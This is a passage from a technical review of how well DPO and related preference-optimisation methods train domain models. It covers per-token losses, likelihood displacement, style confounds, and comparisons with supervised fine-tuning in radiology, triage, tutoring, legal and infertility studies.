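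The researchers compared their own method, FIRE-MPO, with DPO and MMedPO. MMedPO weights each pair by its clinical importance but still gives each report one score. Models trained with the three methods scored the same chest X-ray reports and incorrect versions of them. A tagging program picked out the medical words, such as findings, locations and measurements. For each report, the researchers added up the log-ratios of the medical words and recorded which model had the highest total, or the lowest if the report was incorrect. They did the same for the other words. By chance, each model would win on a third of the reports.

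| Share of reports won | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports, medical words | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct reports, other words | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Incorrect reports, medical words | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Incorrect reports, other words | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

The researchers conclude that DPO places little of its reward on clinical content, but these figures can't show that, because win rates don't measure how a method divides its reward. DPO could put most of its reward on medical words and still lose nearly every comparison if the other methods rewarded those words more. The figures do show that DPO separates correct from incorrect findings less strongly than FIRE-MPO. The similar results on the other words suggest that FIRE-MPO did not win just by moving further from the reference model everywhere. The incorrect reports came from FIRE-MPO's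 own preference pairs, which may have helped it, but it won just as often on the correct reports.

### Rewarding only the words that differ

FIRE-MPO starts from an answer the model generated. If the answer contains a clinical error, a language model corrects only the wrong words, and the corrected version becomes the preferred output. If the answer is right, the language model inserts a plausible error to create the dispreferred output. The loss counts only the words that differ. In the chest X-ray example, an edited pair would differ only in "left" and "right", so the whole margin would come from those two words.

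The method also penalises the model for moving away from the reference model at individual tokens. Another term uses a copy of the image with noise over the relevant area and reverses the preference, so the model isn't rewarded for a correct answer that the image no longer supports.

The researchers tested two models on two sets of radiology questions and on writing chest X-ray reports. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, averaged 61.2 before training, 64.5 after DPO and 69.7 after FIRE-MPO, which was 5.3 points above DPO before rounding. Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, scored 63.2 before training, 62.7 after DPO and 67.4 after FIRE-MPO, 4.7 points above DPO.

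Both the edited pairs and the new loss helped. On SLAKE, one of the question sets, DPO scored 62.0 with pairs written in the style of the reference answers and 64.3 with the edited pairs. Replacing DPO's loss with the new one added 1.8 points with the reference-style pairs and 3.8 with the edited pairs. The noisy images added only about 0.4 points to the overall average.

Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the medical model averaged 61.5, below ordinary DPO and barely above the untrained model. Its report-writing score fell from 71.6 before training to 58.4. A team that limits the loss to a few decisive words therefore also needs a way to keep the rest of the text from getting worse.

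No clinician wrote or compared these pairs, and a language model and an automatic metric did the scoring. The study shows that a model can learn known clinical differences from the loss, but it doesn't test how well a model would learn a radiologist's own preferences that way. Limiting the loss to the differing words also makes little difference when two experts wrote their reports independently, because nearly every word differs.

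Other methods adjust the weight of each token instead of leaving most of them out. Zhao, Wang and Wu's method updates the weights from the model's own signals during training, and improved on DPO by up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the dispreferred output according to how their updates interact with the updates for the preferred output. These methods can handle freely written pairs, but their weights come from the model, so the tokens with the most weight may not be the ones the expert cared about.

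### When style is easier to learn than findings

In the radiology study, the model that copied the length of the reference answers got better at ranking preferred outputs above dispreferred ones without making medical progress. Accuracy on SLAKE's open questions was 47.5% before training and 47.8% after DPO on pairs that each contained a reference answer and one of the model's own. It reached 52.4% when both outputs in a pair followed the reference style, and 55.4% when both kept the model's style.

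On the other question set, VQA-RAD, matching both outputs to the reference style worked better than matching both to the model's style (61.2% against 58.1% overall). Sharing a style seems to be what matters, whichever style it is.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, found a smaller effect when training models to write chest X-ray reports. They had GPT-4o write preferred reports that combined the findings of the reference report with the wording of the model's own attempt. Using the raw reference reports as the preferred ones instead slightly improved word-overlap scores but lowered all the clinical scores. A combined measure of accuracy on 14 kinds of abnormality fell one to two points from 65.4 but stayed above the model's pre-DPO score of 62.7.

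Rewriting a report can also introduce clinical errors. Hu and colleagues used a separate program to list which findings the model had missed, invented or wrongly marked as present or absent, then gave the list to GPT-4o. In a version of the experiment that corrected only outright errors, training on matched pairs made with this list raised the same accuracy measure from 62.7 to 64.5. Training on pairs made without the list lowered it to 61.5. An expert who checks rewritten pairs should therefore check the facts again, even if the original report was correct.

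Hu and colleagues also made style nearly useless as a clue. For each incorrect report, they searched the training data for a similar X-ray that the report would describe correctly. They then trained the model to prefer the correct report for the original X-ray and the other report for the similar one. Each report is preferred once and dispreferred once, so favouring short reports in general doesn't help the model. One model's average score across the 14 abnormalities rose from 38.9 to 42.0 with matched pairs and ordinary DPO, and to 43.7 with the swapped images. A similar approach might work for text, for example by using two patients where the right dose for each is the wrong dose for the other.

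### When the preferred output becomes less likely

Even a loss that concentrates on the right words depends only on the gap between the two outputs' log-probabilities. If the preferred report's log-probability rises by 0.5 and the dispreferred report's falls by 1.5, the gap grows by 2. It also grows by 2 if they fall by 1 and 3 respectively, so the loss is the same. But in the second case, the model becomes only about 37% as likely as before to write the report that the radiologist chose.

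*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which the log-probability of the preferred outputs falls during training even as the loss falls.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the developers of PLC-DPO, explain in *Rethinking DPO* why training often takes this route. Suppose the preferred output starts with a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one with 0.1. Raising the preferred output's probability to 1 would widen the gap between their log probabilities by only $\log 2.5$, or 0.92. Cutting the dispreferred output's probability to 0.01 widens it by 2.3, and further cuts can widen it without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum even if the preferred output's probability never rises.

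When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and dispreferred outputs fell, with the dispreferred one falling more steeply. Few teams would repeat their data that often, but displacement also occurs in more ordinary training. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred output's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then declined steadily.

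Displacement can be harmless, as when "Opacity in the left lower lobe" loses probability to "Left lower lobe opacity", which means the same thing. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse outputs, such as "The lungs are clear" in this example. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct. Many questions in medicine and law also have few correct answers, so the same concern applies to them.

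### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other ways of writing "yes".

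They explain this geometrically. A language model represents each possible next word as a vector $W$ and gives a high score to words whose vectors align with its current internal state. A DPO update moves that state in the direction $W_{\text{preferred}} - W_{\text{dispreferred}}$. If the two words are similar, much of what their vectors share cancels, and an unrelated word can align better with what remains than the preferred word does.

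An invented example in two dimensions shows how this can favour "Yes". Let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The update direction is then (0, −1). For a step of size 2, and if the word vectors stay fixed, the scores and probabilities change as follows:

| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Change in score | 0 | −2 | +1 |
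| Probability after | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but "Yes" has gained most of the probability that they lost. Real training also changes the word vectors, which can help the preferred word, so this displacement is not inevitable.

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal was labelled as preferred over an answer that complied. But for more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model ranked them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Similarly, if a pharmacist had to choose between two answers that both warned about warfarin, training the model against the rejected one might make an answer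 without a warning more likely.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the squeezing effect, which concentrates probability on the model's most likely answer, is stronger when the dispreferred output is already very unlikely. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. If each answer has its own adjustable score, every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability. After one step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002, so only the most likely answer has gained. This helps if that answer is correct, but a domain model may be confidently wrong. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds that the margin can keep improving while this happens, so it would not reveal the problem.

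In long outputs, displacement is concentrated in a few words. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) found that after DPO on UltraFeedback, the log-probabilities of most tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had moved by less than 2.5, but the largest fall in an output was typically around 10. This helps explain why a model's writing can improve while its preferred outputs become less likely. In a radiology report, the consequences would depend on whether the word that became less likely was one like "left", which gives the location of a finding, or one like "appears", which expresses uncertainty.

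### Do near-identical pairs make displacement worse?

*GAW-PO* cites earlier findings that displacement is most likely when the two outputs differ in only a few tokens. That would put minimal-change pairs, such as the edited regulatory reports and FIRE-MPO's answers, at high risk. However, Razin and colleagues found a link between similarity and displacement only when they measured similarity in the model's internal representations.

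Their measure, the CHES score, uses the vectors that represent the model's internal state at each position. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors over the preferred output and $H_l$ the sum over the dispreferred one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

In one experiment, researchers trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between sets. The higher a set's score, the more the log-probabilities of its preferred outputs fell, and with the lowest scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict these changes. But UltraFeedback's answers come from different models, so it probably contains few pairs that differ by a single word, and this result is weak evidence about such pairs.

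The formula doesn't settle the matter either. Two identical outputs score zero and have no effect on training, so a pair that differs by one word should score close to zero. A pair with a long dispreferred output can score well above that, which makes the edited pair look fairly safe. But Razin and colleagues filtered the refusal data with a length-corrected version of the score, which would probably rank the edited pair among the most similar.

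Pairs with minimal changes gave better results than ordinary pairs in both the regulatory and the radiology experiments. This suggests that a pair is most likely to harm training when its outputs are similar in substance, like two adequate refusals. Two radiology reports that differ only in saying "left" or "right" share nearly all their words, but that difference is what the model needs to learn. A filter based only on similarity could discard such pairs.

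### Holding the preferred output up

A common remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Training then raises the log-probability of the preferred output with weight $\beta\sigma(-m) + \alpha$. With the common values $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, DPO contributes 0.05 to this weight at the start and the SFT term contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin grows. Cho and colleagues warn that a large $\alpha$ turns training mostly into imitation, while a small one leaves the problem unsolved. If the preferred outputs are reference reports, the SFT term also trains the model directly on their style.

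Adding an SFT term to DPO has had mixed results. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop, but DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Im and colleagues found that adding the term cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score from 21.7 to 4.1. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, that score fell only from 23.7 to 20.1, and the average over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 2.8 points below the starting model's to 3.9 points above it.

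Cho and colleagues limit the push against the dispreferred output instead. In the DPO margin, they replace its current probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so suppressing the dispreferred output can widen the gap by at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Widening it further requires raising the probability of the preferred output. For a single pair, the preferred output provably keeps at least half its original probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

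On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 with this method, 72.7 with DPO and 73.5 with DPO plus an SFT term. The differences are small and come from single training runs, and there are no results here for either this method or the filter in a specialist field.

### Which dispreferred outputs carry the wanted information?

Some researchers recommend a strong contrast between the two outputs, and others a minimal one. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that the dispreferred outputs should instead reflect the change the developer wants. They define the differential information between two models as the ratio of their probabilities for each output, rescaled to sum to one. If $\pi^*$ is the model the developer wants and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$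 is large for outputs that should become more common and small for those that should become rarer.

Suppose that the preferred outputs come from the reference model itself. This is roughly true if SFT on the preferred outputs came first. DPO then arrives at $\pi^*$ if the dispreferred outputs follow the distribution

$$\pi_l(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

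Pan and colleagues' formula for the trained model gives the same result when the preferred distribution equals the reference model's. For three possible answers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Good answer | Middling answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model and preferred outputs | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wanted model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ideal dispreferred outputs, $\beta = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
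| Ideal dispreferred outputs, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

At the usual $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal dispreferred outputs are almost the same mixture as the preferred ones, with slightly more bad answers. In theory, a dispreferred set made up entirely of glaring errors would push the model far beyond the intended change. Real training normally stops well before the theoretical optimum, so a stronger contrast between preferred and dispreferred outputs may still be useful.

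The formula also gives a reason to match style. Suppose a hospital wants its model to name the correct side more often without changing anything else. The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*$ is then higher for reports that name the wrong side but doesn't depend on length or phrasing. The dispreferred reports should therefore have the same mixture of lengths and phrasings as the preferred ones. Individual pairs can differ in style, as long as no style is systematically preferred.

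The argument depends on strong assumptions. The change from the dispreferred source to the reference model must have the same pattern as the change from the reference model to the wanted model $\pi^*$, up to the power $\beta$. The pairs must also cover all possible outputs, which 250 expert pairs cannot do. Nobody can calculate $\pi^*$ for a real specialism, since a developer who had that model would not need to train it.

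Won and colleagues confirmed the result with artificial distributions that met the assumptions. They also showed that DPO on UltraFeedback and another general-purpose dataset produced higher reward-model scores than a version without the reference model. That supports the form of the DPO loss, but it doesn't test their recipe for dispreferred outputs.

One explanation of displacement is that when a preference involves many qualities at once, such as tone, detail and helpfulness, training spreads probability over a wider range of outputs, which lowers the probability of the preferred ones. The squeezing effect would instead concentrate probability on the output that was already most likely. Both could occur in different data, and neither theory can yet predict which will dominate for a given set of expert pairs.

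To test their explanation, Won and colleagues built a variant of DPO that raises the preferred output's probability without raising the dispreferred one's. On one dataset, it scored 24.0 on Arena-Hard, a test of general instructions, while ordinary DPO scored between 25.4 and 30.0. On eight question-answering tests, many of them about factual knowledge, the variant did better than DPO. Displacement may therefore be worth accepting to get a better general assistant, but not in a model that has to give the correct dose. A team can watch for it by tracking the preferred outputs' log-probability separately from the margin, and by having an expert read what the model writes after training.

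## Do domain models trained on such pairs get better?

Domain models trained on expert preference pairs usually beat the untuned model. It is less clear whether they beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data, which is the comparison a hospital or law firm needs, since SFT is cheaper. The measured improvement also depends heavily on who judges the outputs and whether the judge shares the biases in the labels.

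### Clinical tasks with short answers

Savage and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained each of two general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama3 and Mistral2, with SFT and then with DPO on the same examples. The classification and triage results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found and have a maximum of 1.

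| Task | Model | Untuned | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Who should answer a message (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Is the message urgent? (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| | Mistral2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Medical exam questions (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
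| | Mistral2 | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Summaries of discharge notes (1 to 5) | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral2 | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

The paper gives two values for Mistral2 after SFT on the second task. The lower one is more likely to be correct, because the statistical test found no difference from the untuned model's score of 0.49.

DPO did not make either model better at recognising an infection. The task follows a strict rule (white cells in the urine plus urinary symptoms), and SFT on 300 examples had already made both models nearly perfect at it.

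For triage, one of the physician authors labelled real patient messages, and the models were trained on 1,300 of them. DPO helped Llama3 on both triage questions and Mistral2 on only one. Each question has only two possible answers, so if "physician" is right, "medical assistant" must be wrong, and the rejected answer adds no information. The gain therefore can't come from rejected answers helping a model recognise more complex patterns, as Savage and colleagues suggest. It must come from the loss itself or from the second round of training, and a control group given a second round of SFT would have helped to separate the two. The same physician also labelled the test messages, and the team left out ambiguous ones, so the scores measure how well the models learned one doctor's triage habits on fairly clear cases.

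The exam questions are better evidence. Each pair matched the correct answer from the exam's key with a random wrong option, presumably written to seem plausible. The models had to answer in their own words, without seeing the options. Two physicians compared each answer with the key and agreed on 97.2% of them. On 410 questions, DPO raised Llama3's score by 8 points and Mistral2's by 7, and both gains were statistically significant. However, the pairs did not record expert preferences, so these gains show the effect of training on correct answers and plausible mistakes.

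### When the judge wrote the preferred outputs

In the discharge summary task, GPT-4 wrote the 4,500 preferred summaries, a much weaker Llama2 model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 then graded the trained models' output. DPO's gains over SFT were statistically significant but small, at 0.13 and 0.10 points on the five-point scale. The pairs taught the models to write more like GPT-4 and less like Llama2, so if GPT-4 gives higher grades to its own style, that alone could produce gains of this size without making the summaries more useful to doctors.

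*Empathy by Design* (Umucu, Solis and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It trained models to advise people who care for relatives with dementia. For each of 1,000 questions, a language model wrote one answer that was friendly, simple and free of prescriptions, and another that was rude and technical, prescribed medication and could be twice as long. Training on these pairs with DPO made three models' answers easier to read and raised their empathy scores. However, a language model assigned those scores, using criteria close to the instructions for writing the pairs, and no caregiver or clinician rated the answers.

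The empathy scores rose from 0.70 to 0.73 for a Llama model, from 0.71 to 0.76 for a Mistral model and from 0.52 to 0.72 for a DeepSeek model. The first two gains are modest, given how crude the contrast was. Factual correctness scores rose by about 0.05 for Llama and Mistral and 0.20 for DeepSeek. These gains are more interesting because the pairs were mostly about tone, but the reference answers also came from language models. Umucu and colleagues say SFT did less well than DPO but omit its figures, so their results mainly show an improvement over the untuned models.

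### A maths tutor, and how to count ties

Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, trained models to reply to a pupil's worked solution. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to each of 5,878 wrong solutions generated by language models. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each with a different flaw, such as a factual error or giving away the final answer, which made 29,390 pairs. When GPT-4.1 tried to make a reply unclear, it often produced a harmless paraphrase, so the team gave those pairs half the weight of the others.

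An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these pairs kept miscopying numbers from the problem or the pupil's work. The team added 20,000 pairs whose rejected reply contained an altered number, and used the resulting model for the human evaluation. Ten annotators compared replies in 35 conversations. They were students and professors, mainly from language processing, not school maths teachers.

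Annotators preferred the SFT model to the untuned one in 67.6% of cases, but the DPO model to the SFT model in only 35.3%. The other 64.7% includes ties as well as wins for SFT, because annotators could also call two replies equally good or equally poor. The two preference rates correspond to 23 and 12 conversations out of 34, so 22 conversations in the second comparison were either ties or wins for SFT. DPO won more often than SFT only if at least 11 of those 22 were ties.

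That many ties is plausible because the pupil's solution was correct in about half of the larger test sample, which leaves a tutor little to do except say so. In one published example, the SFT model replies "That's right on. Want another try?" and the DPO model replies "Nicely completed. Would you like more practice?" Petukhova and colleagues conclude that DPO improved the tutor. Annotators often faulted the SFT replies for errors or weak guidance, which gives this conclusion some support, but 34 conversations are too few to establish a small advantage.

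The annotators also preferred the DPO model to GPT-5 in 54.3% of cases, mostly because GPT-5 gave away the answer. When GPT-5 judged the same replies, it ranked its own above the DPO model's in most cases. GPT-5 also judged factual accuracy in the automatic evaluation, so those results need some caution. When the 8-billion-parameter model was given the correct solution and told whether the pupil was right, its replies were factually accurate in 59.7% of cases after SFT, 60.1% after DPO on the original pairs, and 70.1% with the extra number pairs.

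The team compared SFT with DPO on the original pairs for two sizes of Qwen model, each with four different amounts of information about the problem. DPO made replies more accurate when the pupil was wrong but less accurate when the pupil was right, which the averages don't show. Each effect appeared in seven of the eight comparisons. Accuracy probably fell when the pupil was right because every original pair concerned a wrong solution.

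GPT-4.1-nano, which the team trained through OpenAI's service, had the largest drop in accuracy with correct pupils, from 92.5% after SFT to 63.2% after DPO. In one case, a pupil had correctly worked out the takings from 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each, and the model asked whether this meant 23 × 4 or 4 × 23. A clinic whose pairs all concern dangerous prescriptions might similarly train a model that flags safe ones.

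### Models that judge legal answers

DPO's largest advantage over SFT comes from models that choose between answers rather than write them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* trains models to choose between two answers to a question about retrieved documents. A model is right if it gives the answer labelled as better a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50%. Of the 2,540 training pairs, 1,600 were general and 940 were about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

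| Test, with an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model | Untuned | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, 373 pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Legal questions, 156 pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

DPO gained 15.9 and 35.3 points over the untuned model, while SFT gained 3.5 and 1.9. The researchers attribute the gap to SFT not training the model against the rejected answer. The comparison strongly favours DPO, because the test measures almost exactly what the DPO loss rewards. The researchers did not test whether the trained models write better legal answers.

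The 91.7% also calls for caution, because one language model labelled the legal pairs for both training and testing, and no lawyer checked those labels. In 138 of the 156 test pairs, the label depended on whether the model should answer or say that the documents were insufficient. The label depended on the quality of a legal answer in only the other 18.

The original refusals were about 11 tokens long, while the answers they were paired with ran to roughly 100, which made length an easy clue. The researchers therefore had the untuned Ministral model write longer replacements. It wrote a confident answer from general knowledge to replace the rejected refusal when the documents contained the answer, and a longer refusal to replace the preferred one when they didn't. The researchers used the same method for training and test pairs, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognise the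 replacements.

Two American tests avoid this problem because their correct answers come from statutes and bar exam questions. On 500 yes/no questions about housing law, DPO raised the Ministral model's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untuned model had answered "yes" to almost everything, and training largely corrected this. On 117 bar exam questions, the score rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error. Two Qwen models gained 0 to 2.6 points on these tests. The benefit therefore carries over to other law in at least one case, but it is much smaller than 35 points and varies widely between models.

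### Nine versions of DPO for medical images

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found SFT a much stronger competitor to DPO in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*. They tested nine versions of DPO on two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, using 10,000 examples from each model's earlier training data. Most versions used the reference answer as the preferred output. The rejected output might be an answer to which GPT-4o had added false details, or the model's own answer to a blurred image. Some versions kept the text the same and contrasted the original image with a damaged one.

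Every version improved accuracy on questions about radiology and pathology images, but so did SFT:

| | Untuned | SFT | Range of the nine DPO versions | Versions that beat SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 38.7% | 41.0% | 39.0–42.0% | 3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 49.1% | 51.9% | 49.6–53.2% | 4 |

Even the best versions beat SFT by only 1.0 and 1.3 points, and a team could not have known in advance which version to choose. The reference answers for these questions come from clinicians and existing datasets, so a judge's preferences do not explain the result.

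The effects on longer outputs were inconsistent. Seven of the nine versions, as well as SFT, made LLaVA-Med's chest X-ray reports less complete, while HuatuoGPT-Vision's reports barely changed. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's apparent benefit may come from additional training of any kind.

The expert review showed a larger difference between SFT and DPO than the automatic scores did. Two experts checked 40 image captions and 40 chest X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. They found severe misreadings of the image in 82.5% of the untuned model's captions, 85% after SFT and 50% after DPO with GPT-4o's false details. For reports, the shares were 82.5%, 77.5% and 57.5%. Minor errors became more common, so some of the severe errors had probably turned into minor ones. Even after DPO, the model seriously misread half the images it captioned, which makes it of no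 use in a clinic.

Kim and colleagues then made 10,000 new pairs aimed at four errors the experts had often seen, such as confusing left with right or naming the wrong body part. GPT-4o changed only the relevant word, much as in the minimally edited radiology reports. After DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-Med reached 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine versions. Some of that gain may come from choosing examples that mention sides, body parts and types of scan. The comparison doesn't include an SFT model trained on the same examples, so it's hard to say how much the rejected answers contributed.

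### Matching the chart or convincing a specialist

The studies so far don't show whether a better automatic score means a more useful answer. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) examines this directly. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter medical model on 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. From a patient's history and test results, the model had to produce a diagnosis, a treatment, a drug regimen and a starting dose, with its reasoning. The decisions in the training data came from the patients' charts, and a language model wrote the reasoning, following examples by two specialists.

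After SFT, the team selected 1,678 training cases, giving extra weight to rare treatments and to those the model often confused. They used about nine-tenths of these cases for DPO and, separately, for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that needs no preference pairs. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each case, a program scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The score here depended only on whether an answer matched the chart's decisions, not on its reasoning.

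| On 821 new cases | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Diagnosis, at least one part correct | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Average error in starting dose (units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the best average accuracy on the first three measures, at 77.1% against 76.7% for SFT and 76.0% for DPO. The lead is very small, and even GRPO's gain on treatment was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

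DPO more than halved the share of diagnoses that were at least partly correct. The model writes diagnoses as free text, whereas it chooses the other decisions from short lists. With longer training, accuracy on treatment also fell, from 75% after one pass through the data to 12% after two. It fell to 9% in a ten-pass run, even though that run was set to stop when the loss on separate validation cases stopped improving. Likelihood displacement would explain this pattern, although Liu and colleagues did not report the probabilities of the preferred outputs.

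Two specialists in reproductive medicine, both co-authors, then reviewed 100 cases without knowing which model wrote each answer. They saw only the SFT and GRPO models' answers and the plan from the patient's chart, so DPO was evaluated only by automatic scores. They chose the SFT answer as best in 51.2% of judgements, the GRPO answer in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%. Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox" because the doctors chose GRPO's answers less often than SFT's, even though GRPO had higher automatic scores.

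The specialists agreed poorly, however. In choices between SFT and GRPO, one preferred SFT in 77.5% of cases and the other in only 54%, close to an even split. On the separate ratings from 1 to 5, their weighted kappa was 0.05. This overstates their disagreement, because nearly all the ratings were 4 or 5, and 94% of the paired ratings were within a point of each other. But the specialists gave identical ratings only 41% of the time, and the models' average ratings differed by no more than 0.12. Liu and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

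The paradox may also be less strange than it sounds, because training a model to match charts more closely would not necessarily make specialists like its answers more. The automatic measures count an answer as right if it matches the chart, but the specialists preferred the SFT model's answer to the charted plan in 69.3% of direct comparisons. Their feasibility ratings for treatment plans hardly depended on whether the dose or regimen matched the chart. They may have valued coherent reasoning, or they may have been unable to spot a wrong dose in a fluent answer. The second explanation would be worrying for anyone who relies on experts to label such pairs.

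### Which tasks gain, and by how much?

| Study | Source of the training labels | Training data | Judge, and what it shares with the labels | DPO compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues, triage | One physician | 1,300 messages | The same physician's labels | Better in three of four tests |
| Savage and colleagues, exam questions | Exam key | 4,095 questions | Physicians, using the same kind of key | 7–8 points better |
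| Savage and colleagues, summaries | GPT-4 preferred over Llama2 | 4,500 notes | GPT-4, which wrote the preferred summaries | 0.10–0.13 points better out of 5 |
| Umucu and colleagues | Instructions to a language model | 1,000 pairs | Automatic measures close to those instructions | No SFT figures |
| Petukhova and colleagues | GPT-5 preferred over spoiled copies | 29,390 pairs, plus 20,000 with wrong numbers | Ten people who had not made the labels | Preferred in 35.3% of cases, with ties possible |
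| *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* | Existing general labels, and a language model for the legal pairs | 2,540 pairs | For the legal test, labels from the same language model | 12.4 and 33.4 points better |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly reference answers preferred over damaged ones | 10,000 examples per model | Existing answer keys for image questions | 2.3 points worse to 1.3 better |
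| Liu and colleagues | Patients' charts | About 1,500 cases | Other charts from the same hospital | 0.7 points worse on average, and far worse on diagnosis |

The clearest gains are on tasks where the model has to pick or name one answer and the test checks that answer, such as exam questions, triage and choosing between two legal answers. This pattern isn't reliable, since the image questions and most of the infertility decisions also have definite answers and gained little or nothing. Easy tasks such as recognising an infection leave no room for improvement after SFT. For longer writing, the gains were small or uneven, or the judge had too much in common with the labels. For a new domain model, it is reasonable to hope for an improvement of a few points over SFT, but there is a real chance of none.

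None of these studies tested the effect of label quality by training on the same pairs with more and less accurate labels. Three changed the pairs in other ways, and those changes often mattered more than moving from SFT to DPO. DPO barely improved the tutor's factual accuracy until the team added the pairs with wrong numbers. LLaVA-Med gained more from the pairs aimed at known errors than from switching from SFT to the best ordinary version of DPO. For the legal models, DPO on the original mixture of general and legal pairs gained 6.7 points over the untuned model. The gain rose to 25.6 points after the researchers balanced the lengths, though they balanced the test pairs in the same way.

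These six studies are not a survey of the field, but none of them used training pairs that an expert had created by reading two answers and choosing the better one, as the professionals did for Eeyore. Experts instead supplied triage decisions, exam keys and treatment plans. The results therefore show what DPO can do with correct answers and artificial mistakes, but provide very little evidence about the value of a judgement like the pharmacist's.

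## Which ways of improving the labels work?

A project can improve its labels before, during or after the experts' work. For most methods, the evidence shows only that labellers agree more or that careless ones are easier to spot. Few studies then train a domain model on the improved labels.

### Complete prompts and written criteria

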